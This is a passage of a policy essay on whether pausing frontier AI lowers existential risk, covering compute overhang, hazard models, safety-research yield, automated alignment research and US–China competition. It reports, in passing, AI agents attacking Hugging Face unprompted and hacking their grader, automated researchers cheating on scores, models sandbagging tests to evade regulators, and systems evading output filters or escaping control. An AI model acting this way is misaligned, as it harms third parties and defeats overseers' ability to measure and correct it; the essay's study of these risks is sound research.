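*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* quotes some estimates by Toby Ord that roughly match the lowest rate in the table. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and gives similar figures for climate change and other environmental damage. He puts the total natural risk, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. These add up to roughly 0.3 percent per century. His estimate of about 10 percent for AI this century already assumes that people will work hard to make AI safe.

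On those figures, nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters are poor reasons to hurry. The case for hurrying depends mostly on technologies that are still developing, such as synthetic biology, which could eventually let small groups cause a catastrophe. The risk from these technologies is even harder to estimate. Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgements and the 0.1 percent is a round number that economists have reused, so either could be wrong by a factor of ten.

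The 2022 paper guesses that AI risk would be 50 percent if superintelligence arrived at once, and that each year of safety research would lower it by about one point. It concludes that humanity should speed AI up only if other risks exceed about 1 percent a year. That threshold is too low on the paper's own numbers. A year's delay would raise the chance of surviving AI from 50 to 51 percent, and a background risk of about 2 percent would be needed to cancel that gain.

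Most proposed pauses are also much shorter than ten years. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would add about 0.05 percentage points of risk.

The calculation assumes that advanced AI would remove the background risk as soon as it arrived, but AI might increase that risk first. AI that helps a laboratory design a vaccine could also help somebody design a pathogen, and a defender has to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine before it protects anyone. In that case b would be negative for the first few years, and a delay would lower the risk from pandemics as well as the risk from AI. Pausing AI might also slow the dangerous parts of biology if they come to depend on AI. But if biology keeps advancing without AI, a long pause could leave the world facing engineered pathogens without the defences that AI might have provided.

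### Evidence that would help

People who think waiting is dangerous and people who think advancing is dangerous expect different patterns of failure. If the rate of serious incidents per user stays steady for months after an AI model's release, that suggests a substantial state hazard. If most incidents happen during training or in the first weeks of use and then become rare, step hazard is probably larger. Bostrom and others who expect step hazard to dominate would predict the second pattern.

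Comparing fast and slow periods of development would help show whether speed is dangerous in itself. If each gain in capability brings more failures when developers move quickly, ζ is probably above 1, and slowing down would make each gain safer even without new safety research.

For pandemics, researchers could compare how much AI helps people with tasks useful for attack and with those useful for defence. They would also need to know how quickly better AI leads to working vaccines and detection systems, since designs don't protect people until they are built and used.

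Evidence of this kind would help us understand ordinary failures more than a loss of control. An AI system might behave well through years of use and still escape control soon after its developers made it more capable, so a low rate of incidents would not show that the next increase in capability was safe.

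## Does computing power left unused during a pause make later progress more dangerous?

Most proposed pauses would stop companies from building stronger models but let chip makers keep working. This could create a compute overhang, sometimes called a hardware overhang. Once the pause ended, advances that would otherwise have been spread out might come close together.

Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months and it trains a new flagship model each time. Without a pause, it trains models with 1, 2 and 4 units of compute at months 0, 6 and 12. If a one-year pause begins just after the first model, the developer has 4 units when work resumes and can skip the two-unit model. The four-unit model is no stronger than it would have been without the pause, but nobody has had six months of experience with the two-unit model first.

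This can happen even if the chips are running. Under the pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies would use all of them to serve customers, so they would be unused only for capability research.

### The fast-takeoff argument

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made overhang central to her case against a pause in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. The essay was part of an online debate that the blogger Scott Alexander summarises in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. Belrose fears that a pause would lead to a fast takeoff, in which AI systems become far more capable before people can find and correct what goes wrong.

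Alexander argues that gradual progress lets developers find faults in relatively simple systems and fix them before they build stronger ones. A sudden jump could leave them with a system much more powerful than anything they had studied. He expects a pause to slow progress in algorithms very slightly and progress in hardware not at all, so a short pause "simply replaces gradual progress with sudden progress".

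A government could avoid the jump by lifting the restriction slowly, but Belrose doubts that it would. AI would keep advancing in countries outside the pause, and as they caught up, political pressure to end the pause quickly would grow.

The argument applies less well to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. Astral Codex Ten reports that most people in the debate thought companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, and so concluded that the pause would achieve nothing. If they were right about the preparation time, the pause would also have left developers with little to catch up on.

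People have continued to raise this concern since that debate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good", and according to Gan it lists compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Gan also reports the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

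### How much would accumulate?

If compute keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, developers have 4 times as much after a one-year pause and 16 times as much after two years. Under his square-root rule, a developer that returns to its old research share restarts at 2 or 4 times its old speed, respectively.

This rate of growth depends on companies spending more each year. The computing speed that a fixed sum buys has grown much more slowly. For graphics chips, it doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of about a third per year. The trend Gan uses is a fourfold increase per year, so cheaper chips would explain only about a fifth of its doublings. Most of the rest probably come from buying more chips and training for longer.

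| Length of pause | Compute if it doubles every 6 months | Research speed | Compute if only chip prices improve | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | 1.07 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

So the size of the overhang depends mostly on whether investment continues. The AI Futures Project's design gives companies a reason to keep buying chips, since they can use every new one to serve paying customers. But in Gan's scenario, only 45 percent of compute serves customers before the pause. If the pause shifted the rest to customers, the supply of AI services would more than double at once, and companies might order fewer chips until demand caught up. Demand might also grow more slowly if the models on sale stopped improving.

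For a short pause, the left half of the table is probably closer to the truth, because companies order chips and plan data centres well in advance. A long pause is harder to judge, but the overhang would be small if the pause ended investment for good, as some critics expect. Restrictions could also make compute grow faster. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but he notes that a company with a restricted research share might buy extra chips to restore its speed.

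Better algorithms could add to the overhang. The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest weaknesses of its own pause are that companies could generate training data early and store it, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute. Running models is a large part of modern AI research, and halving the compute it needs has much the same effect on that part as doubling the number of chips. If, during a one-year pause, better algorithms doubled what each chip could achieve, a developer would restart with the equivalent of eight times its old research compute. By the square-root rule, it would work about 2.8 times as fast.

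How many such improvements accumulate depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. Throughout a pause, they can collect any improvements that small experiments can identify and apply them all when it ends, but the pause delays any that they can identify only in large training runs. Gan's model includes the accumulation of chips but not of ideas. In his equations, research becomes more productive only as the frontier model improves, which doesn't happen during a pause.

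### Overhang in other technologies

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tests the idea against history and answers "No". It first imagines a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Because chips improve throughout the ban, very rapid growth might follow it. The post then looks for similar growth in other technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines.

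*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* finds that overhang is uncommon. The closest case in its discussion on the forum LessWrong is the land speed record, where some catching up happened but didn't last. Few people put much effort into that technology, though. Something similar may have happened to the total tonnage of the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers. The size of a navy also depends more on how threatened a country feels than on what its shipyards can build.

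Some of this applies to AI. A better engine doesn't make a car faster until someone redesigns the rest of the car, and a developer with four times the chips may likewise have to do much of the research it missed. But a reader commenting on the AI Impacts post suggested that AI may differ from most technologies, which advance only as fast as research into them. AI may be limited mainly by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier work continues.

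Gan's square root is a compromise between these views. If research speed didn't depend on compute, a one-year pause would produce no overhang, and if it were directly proportional to compute, progress would restart four times as fast. The historical cases suggest a weaker dependence, but they are few and none closely resembles AI.

Even in Gan's version, the developer still passes through every level of capability, only faster. Alexander's version is more alarming because he imagines companies using the accumulated hardware at once to train a much stronger model. Which version is more accurate depends on whether developers could skip intermediate models or would need what they learn from each one to build the next.

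### Why catching up can lower risk

In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because the overhang makes later progress faster. After the pause, the developer gets through the takeoff period in 11.2 months instead of 18, so it spends less time exposed to state hazard. It starts at twice its old speed and slows to about 1.35 times its old speed by the end, as it makes up lost time.

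The takeoff finishes 5.2 months late instead of 12 months late. The developer spends an extra year with its weakest and safest system but less time with its most dangerous ones.

This exchange is only worthwhile if danger rises steeply with capability. If systems at every level instead had the same state hazard per month, with the same total over 18 months, the pause would still delay the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months. That delay would add 0.20 to the cumulative hazard and raise the probability of catastrophe by about 4.6 percentage points.

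The timing of the pause matters for the same reason. A developer that pauses at month 15 holds a system with a state hazard about 22 times that of the first system. Waiting a year adds about 0.62 to the cumulative hazard and catching up reduces it by about 0.25, so the probability rises by 7.7 points. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a pause at the start lowers the probability by 2.3 points, and the break-even date moves from month 12.8 to month 30.

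The second half of the capability range, where three quarters of the danger lies, takes 2.9 months without the pause and 2.1 months after it. In Gan's calculation, losing those 0.8 months is a benefit, because the developer has less time in which something can go wrong. Belrose would read the numbers differently, and *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* counts this kind of lost time as a disadvantage, since safety researchers would have less time to study the most advanced models and society would have less time to get used to them.

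If nobody uses those weeks to make anything safer, Gan's accounting is right and losing them lowers risk. If researchers use them well, losing them could add more risk than it removes. The pause gives researchers a year with the weakest system, but that may be a poor substitute for those weeks.

### If rushing makes each step more dangerous

Gan's result also depends on his assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, so catching up adds no step hazard. He acknowledges that faster progress after a pause could add risk if hazard rose more steeply than speed, and calls this "the overhang worry".

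Suppose a gain in capability takes two months at the old speed and has a step hazard of 0.05 a month, or 0.10 in total. At twice the speed, it takes one month. If the hazard rate is proportional to speed, it doubles to 0.10 a month and the total stays at 0.10. If the rate rises with the square of speed, it quadruples to 0.20 a month and the total doubles to 0.20.

State hazard contributes less after the speedup. If it was also 0.05 a month, it contributed 0.10 at the old speed and contributes 0.05 at the new one. The two hazards add up to 0.20 before the speedup, and afterward to 0.15 in the proportional case and 0.25 in the squared case.

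The same change reverses Gan's result. If the monthly rate of step hazard rises with the square of any speedup, and everything else in his scenario stays the same, including the step hazard at each level of capability on the full-speed path, the faster restart adds 0.287 in step hazard. The wait still adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and catching up still reduces state hazard by 0.201. The cumulative hazard therefore rises by 0.114, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 77.7 percent instead of falling to 70.3 percent.

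Whether the pause raises or lowers the overall risk doesn't depend on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. If such a takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the pause still lowers the overall risk by about 2.7 percentage points in the proportional case and raises it by about 1.8 points in the squared case.

If the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, as earlier, the early pause breaks even at a ζ of about 1.6. Belrose in effect claims that ζ is well above 1 after a pause. That could be true if developers cut testing short to catch up with each other, or if they missed a warning sign that they would have seen in a slower sequence of models. ζ would be closer to 1 if the danger came mainly from properties of the new system that more testing at the usual pace would not reveal. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and 1.6 is well within the range of reasonable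 guesses.

Anything that makes the restart faster, such as improved algorithms, would also strengthen whichever effect is larger. In the proportional case, the developer would avoid even more state hazard, while in the squared case, the extra step hazard would grow faster than the reduction in state hazard.

### Stopping chip growth

The most direct remedy is to stop compute from accumulating, for example by capping the production of advanced chips during the pause. If compute stood still for a year in Gan's scenario, the developer would then follow exactly the same path as before, one year late. It would face no extra step hazard from rushing and get no reduction in state hazard. If nobody learned anything, the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by only 0.7 percentage points, whatever the value of ζ.

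A cap on chip production would be hard to introduce and keep. Much of the computing industry uses advanced chips for work unrelated to frontier AI, and chip makers would lose much of their business. The cap would have to apply in every country with the necessary factories. If companies could keep building factories during the pause, production might surge as soon as the cap ended, and the cap would only have delayed the overhang.

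Better algorithms would weaken the cap further. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that training methods become more efficient every year, so it may eventually be possible to train an advanced AI on a laptop. Regulators would then have to restrict ordinary computers ever more severely or give up. He expects this to be a problem for stops that last decades. Over a year or two, the efficiency gains that the AI Futures Project describes are a more immediate concern.

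### Restarting in stages

Another remedy lets chips accumulate but limits how much compute developers can use for capability research after the pause. Gan calculates the limit that would reproduce the old path of progress. After a one-year pause, compute has quadrupled, so a developer that used to spend half of its compute on capability research can match its old speed with one eighth, and must stay at that share for the rest of the takeoff period. Unlike a cap on chip production, this frees the other three eighths for customers or safety research.

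The table shows how each kind of restart changes the probability of catastrophe after an initial 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything. The −4.7 figure is Gan's, and the others come from his equations with a different ζ or a restart at the old pace.

| Restart | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old research share, four times the compute | −4.7 points | +2.7 points | +10.2 points |
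| Old pace, through a limit on research or on chips | +0.7 points | +0.7 points | +0.7 points |

Keeping to the old pace leaves risk 5.4 points higher than an unrestricted restart would if ζ is 1, but 2 points lower if ζ is 2 and 9.5 points lower if ζ is 3. So a staged restart isn't automatically safer when researchers learn nothing. The case for it is stronger if rushing is very dangerous, or if people use the extra months and spare compute to make later systems safer.

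The AI Futures Project proposes something close to a staged restart. It sees a full pause as a stopgap until regulators can set minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research. In its example, those shares are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capability about as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. After a one-year pause in Gan's scenario, the combined 10 percent would be worth 80 percent of the old research compute, so progress would restart at about 89 percent of its old speed. Regulators would then measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares.

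Companies might try to defeat such a system by making their models perform badly in tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. To limit the build-up of training data, companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive access would check how each company used its chips.

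Lifting a limit gradually also takes longer than it might seem. If regulators first allow only as much research compute as before a one-year pause, they might then let the allowance double every three months, twice the usual rate. The developer's total compute, however, keeps doubling every six months. The allowance would therefore take 12 months to reach the amount the developer would use if it devoted the same share of its compute to research as before the pause. If the allowance doubled every four months, this would take 24 months. Even on that slower schedule, research compute would grow faster than it did before the pause, so the restart would be smoother than lifting the limit all at once but still faster than ordinary progress.

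Throughout that time, developers would own powerful chips they could switch to capability research as soon as the government stopped enforcing the limit. The political pressure Belrose expects would also be strongest then, because foreign rivals would have had the whole pause to catch up. If the government gave in early, developers would restart suddenly after all, with even more compute than they had when the pause ended.

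## How much safer does the time gained make later systems?

What researchers learn during a pause can matter far more than the waiting and the catching up. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause. A one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period barely changes that if nobody learns anything and development resumes at its old pace, but lowers it to about 40 percent if safety research is as useful as Gan assumes.

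During such an early pause, a year of research has to remove only about 2 percent of the later hazard to make up for the extra year of exposure. If developers restart quickly and rushing makes each step more dangerous (ζ = 2), it has to remove about 8 percent. Gan's figure is 64 percent. So an early pause would raise total risk only if researchers learned almost nothing of lasting use, or if the pause did harm that this calculation leaves out, such as letting rivals catch up. Research has to remove more of the hazard if the pause begins when systems are already dangerous.

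A pause's benefit depends on the safety yield, which is how much each month of research reduces later hazard, and on transfer, which is the share of that protection that still works once systems become more capable. If a pause adds knowledge S and a share q of it transfers, a later system's hazard is e^(−qS) times what it would have been. A year of research at Gan's yield gives S = 1.03, which removes 64 percent of later hazard if everything transfers, as his baseline assumes, but only 40 percent if half does.

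Research can make today's systems much safer but do little for later ones. For example, a filter that catches every harmful answer from a current chatbot might catch none from a later system that can recognise the filter and word its answers to avoid it.

Nobody has measured either quantity. Gan writes that there is no measurement of how much safety research reduces hazard, and he chose his yield of 8.3 percent a month to match a judgement.

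### Learning without new models

Belrose opposes a pause partly because she thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, stalls without new models to test. She argues that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to build something, see how it fails and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

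As evidence, she pointed out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they mostly did theory, philosophy and toy experiments. She thought much of that work achieved little or was misleading. She expected a pause to bring a similar "winter", in which plausible but false ideas take hold because no experiment refutes them, though she accepted that some good work would still get done.

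The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no general model, while researchers in a pause would still have the strongest one anybody had built. *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, supports Belrose in one respect, since it warns that a developer's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. But a pause that binds everyone would stop the frontier from moving without taking that access away.

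The remaining part of her argument is a worry about diminishing returns. Researchers may learn a lot from a model in its first months and much less later. Suppose the yield starts at Gan's value and halves with each year spent on the same model. One year of research then removes 53 percent of later hazard and two years remove 67 percent, compared with 64 and 87 percent at a constant yield. If the yield halves each year, no pause could remove more than about 78 percent, however long it lasted.

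Amodei, who also thinks a pause in 2023 would have had little point, compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers can now study these failures directly and learn far more. His main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and also tried to hack into the program that graded their work.

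Amodei fears that a swarm with the same misalignment but greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage. What researchers learn now should transfer well if later failures are stronger versions of the ones they can already see, but it may not if stronger systems fail in new ways. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation. Careful procedures and good tests seem more likely to remain useful than a fix for one model's particular fault.

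If researchers need new models to learn from, they would learn more from a slowdown that still produces one occasionally than from a complete halt of the same length, though each new model brings its own step hazard. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, describes developers as needing time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. When lessons from current systems transfer poorly to later ones, one long pause at a single level can't replace the time developers need later.

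### Safety research by AI systems

Better models might also increase the safety gained from the extra time by doing safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three human researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, and the automated ones ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

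Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It then got scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, with access to the other four's findings. An AI monitor rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used test data. The evaluation also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

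For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods kept working when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence that the methods transfer, but the original models were very small, so even a model 4.7 times as large is still small. A takeoff would involve much larger changes in what systems can do.

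Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures these people worked on, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The average was 8.6 hours on the four failures where some human idea improved the model without harming its capabilities. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150.

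Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. They add that researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

The experiment shows that a current model can do useful research on failures that people already know how to measure, but the main trials all used the same model, so we can't tell from them how much a stronger one would add. A smaller trial showed that a model can help align a slightly more capable one, at least on known failures. Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training,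 scored 72 percent.

Known failures may be only part of the danger. Suppose they account for half of the later hazard, and automated research removes nine tenths of that half. Total hazard then falls by 45 percent. Even perfect research on known failures would remove only 50 percent, and any further reduction would require finding failures that nobody has a test for yet.

Failures may get harder to find as models improve. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks become too easy for more capable models, and that some failures have no benchmark because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing for. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment takes far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their case that stronger models will be harder to assess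 rests on these arguments rather than on measurements.

The automated researchers also cheated at times. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of them unchanged methods resubmitted to try for a lucky score. None of these became a reported result, but they point out that the automated researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, describes a danger that remains even if the AI systems doing alignment research are honest. Much of this research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on such tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. People would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system.

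Research done during a pause could increase risk if regulators overestimate how much it has reduced the hazard. For example, if they believe it has removed 90 percent of the hazard when it has removed only half, the remaining hazard is five times what they think. They might then allow an advance that they would have stopped without the research.

### Where the freed compute goes

In Gan's scenario, pausing capability research frees half of a developer's compute. If the developer then uses all its compute to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's pause, learning continues at 0.5 times its usual rate. If it uses the freed half for safety research instead, learning runs at 2.16 times the usual rate, more than four times as fast as in the first case.

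The table applies Gan's equations to a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period, after which development continues on its original path, one year later. The 40 percent is an input, and the other figures are calculated from it.

| Use of compute during the pause | Learning rate | Risk if all knowledge transfers | Risk if half transfers | Risk if none transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to customers | 0.5 | 57% | 66% | 76% |
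| Usual share for safety research | 1 | 40% | 57% | 75% |
| Freed research compute to safety | 2.16 | 15% | 37% | 75% |

How the chips are used makes a difference of 42 percentage points if all of the knowledge transfers and almost none if none of it does. Moving the freed compute to safety research roughly makes up for losing half of the knowledge (37 percent versus 40 percent).

These learning rates depend on Gan's assumption that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. If human researchers' time is the limit, extra chips will add little. Automated researchers would make compute matter more, because a developer could use spare chips to run more of them. If all learning grew with the square root of safety research's share of compute, it would run at 3.3 times the usual rate in the safety version and stop in the customer version.

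The safety version is harder to enforce, however. Under a customers-only pause, inspectors have to confirm that no compute is training or improving a model. If large-scale safety research continues, they also have to distinguish it from capability research, and Belrose considered the two almost inseparable. She gave the example of training with human feedback, which made models less harmful but also much more useful. She expected governments to require approval for safety projects that might improve capability, which would slow them down.

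The methods that the automated researchers found raise the same difficulty, since they are all ways of training a model. A ban on all training would rule them out. A ban that covered only frontier models would let researchers try them on smaller ones, but the results would then have to transfer across a larger gap to later systems.

### One or two years, or many

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it to advance alignment. In his November sequel, he argues that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, including how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

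On 1 December, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even after taking into account the help AI could give them. It calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does more to assert that AI will turn out well than to argue for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside the economic and social effects. But he doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. His doubt is largely about whether what works on today's systems will work on later ones.

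Some of the disagreement comes from different targets, either a large reduction in risk or a very small remaining risk. A fall from 75 to 15 percent meets only the first. In the AI Futures Project's example from August, regulation lowers the risk to 40 percent, which is consistent with its later claim that reaching a low risk takes much more time.

The rest can be expressed as a disagreement about yield. The next table uses Gan's equations again to show how long a pause has to last to bring the risk down from 75 percent. It assumes full transfer, a pause at the start of the takeoff period, and development at the old pace afterwards.

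| Safety yield and use of compute | Pause needed for 10% risk | Pause needed for 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's yield, freed compute to safety | 15 months | 19 months |
| Gan's yield, usual share for safety | 33 months | 47 months |
| One fifth of Gan's yield, freed compute to safety | 93 months | Never |

With a fifth of the yield, a little over a year becomes almost eight years. The risk never falls to 5 percent in that case, because the hazard of waiting alone eventually adds up to more than that. An estimate of the yield could easily be off by a factor of five, so Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree on everything else in this model and still reach their different conclusions.

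More compute may also fail to speed up the most important part of the research. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a forum post, raises the question of whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each result has to come before the next. If it does, a thousand automated researchers working in parallel would help much less than the ten-failure experiment suggests, although faster researchers could still shorten each step.

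Measures now under discussion would gain much less than a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait before new models help improve later ones would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months, if the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain about four weeks if it lasted throughout the takeoff period. Anthropic's six-week delay to the first stage of training would gain only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though the AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates this gain.

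If we use Gan's figure for the yield of safety research and assume the usual research effort, a gain of 3.5 to 5 months would remove 26 to 35 percent of later hazard, before counting the danger during the extra time. Four weeks would remove about 8 percent, and three days less than 1 percent. A company would have to move people and chips into safety research during a short delay to get more from it.

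### What researchers could measure

Companies could test now, without any pause, whether safety methods transfer to later models, because they already have several generations of models. Researchers could develop a method using only an older model, then apply it unchanged to each newer one and measure how much of the improvement remains. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest training a forecaster to predict one generation's unknown failures from information about earlier generations. Researchers could use past generations to measure how often such forecasts were right.

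A trial could also imitate the conditions that worry Belrose. One team would work only with year-old models and another with the newest ones. Both would then test their methods on a model that neither had seen. If the first team did nearly as well, research could continue productively through a one-year pause. Repeating the trial with older and older models would show how quickly the returns to research diminish as a pause lengthens.

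To test whether stronger models make better safety researchers, somebody could give several generations of AI the same failures to investigate, with the same compute and time. The trial should include models in which the organisers have hidden faults. Counting how often an automated researcher declares these models safe would measure the rate of the undetected errors that Bowkis and his co-authors fear, at least for faults that people know how to plant.

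Results like these would be benchmark scores, and using them to estimate hazard would still take judgement. Halving the number of deceptive answers doesn't necessarily halve the chance that an AI system escapes control. Transfer, the share of a method's effect that carries over from one generation of systems to the next, is easier to study because it is a ratio. If only a third carries over, even less will probably last through a whole takeoff period, and a calculation that assumes full transfer will make an early pause look much safer than it is.

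## What happens if rivals keep going or cheat?

If a careful company stops building stronger models, its competitors can carry on. By the time it resumes, they may be close behind it or ahead. Everyone then reaches the most dangerous stage of development in a closer race, which makes it harder to hold back a model or repeat a safety test. The companies that kept going may also be the least careful ones. Countries face the same problem, so many supporters of a pause think it has to cover both the United States and China.

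### How long a lead lasts

Gan argues that a follower six months behind would need more than six months to catch up after the leader stops, because much of a follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already worked out. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month.

Catch-up time is how long a leader that stops would stay ahead. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the follower's speed from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. The follower starts at a speed of a + δG and slows down as the gap shrinks. It draws level after

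T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. Suppose the lead is six months and copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial speed. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has closed only 69 percent of the gap and is moving at less than half its original speed. It draws level after 12 months. Without any copying, it would have needed six.

The 12 months are an assumption. Gan takes both the lead and the catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much copying would make them consistent. In his full model, where research speeds up as compute grows, the result is 81 percent, but nobody has measured the real share.

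A leader that only slows down can stay ahead for much longer. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed, so the leader keeps its lead if it puts at least 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research. If it puts in only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But a leader that stays just above the minimum ends up with so small a lead that, if it stopped later because something went wrong, the follower would catch up almost immediately.

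Better security would help by making the leader harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what restrictions on chip exports might do, raises it to 13.3 months.

### Slowing down while a rival races

Gan also simulates total risk if the follower never slows down. He assumes the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The middle columns show whose AI causes the catastrophe, and don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

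| What the leader does | Global risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Global risk if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, freed compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capability and 25% into safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
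| Follows a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Does research with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

In this scenario, the risk falls from 80 to 29 percent if only the leader pauses, even though the follower uses the year to catch up. As in the case without a rival, most of the benefit comes from using the freed compute for safety research.

Two of the other measures raise the risk when a rival keeps racing. One is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the hazard rate below a set limit, while the leader moves the freed compute into safety research. The other is a rule to do research with older models. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule lowers it to 68 percent. With a racing rival, the ceiling raises the risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the rule raises it to 87 percent.

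The difference comes from when each measure slows the leader. In an open race, the leader gets through the last and most dangerous levels quickly, and the follower is still at a safer level when the race ends. The ceiling and the older-models rule slow the leader mainly at those last levels, which gives the follower time to build equally capable systems with less safety knowledge. Under the ceiling, the leader's share of the risk falls by 18 percentage points, but the follower's rises by 34. An early pause mostly avoids this, because the follower catches up while both sides' systems are still relatively weak.

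Except for those in the last column, these figures apply only if the danger from both sides ends as soon as one side finishes the takeoff period. That might happen if the winner used its AI to stop the other side's AI from causing harm. If the danger from the follower continues instead, the leader's pause lowers the global risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

Sharing safety knowledge would then make a large difference. If the leader pauses and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47 percent. With only the pause or only the sharing, it is 94 percent. For sharing to help, the leader must have made safety progress worth adopting, and the follower must adopt it before reaching the dangerous levels itself.

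### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the US lead over China are judgements, and most are around half a year. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An earlier forecast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, put China three to six months behind. In December 2026, Lifland wrote that the lead was far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

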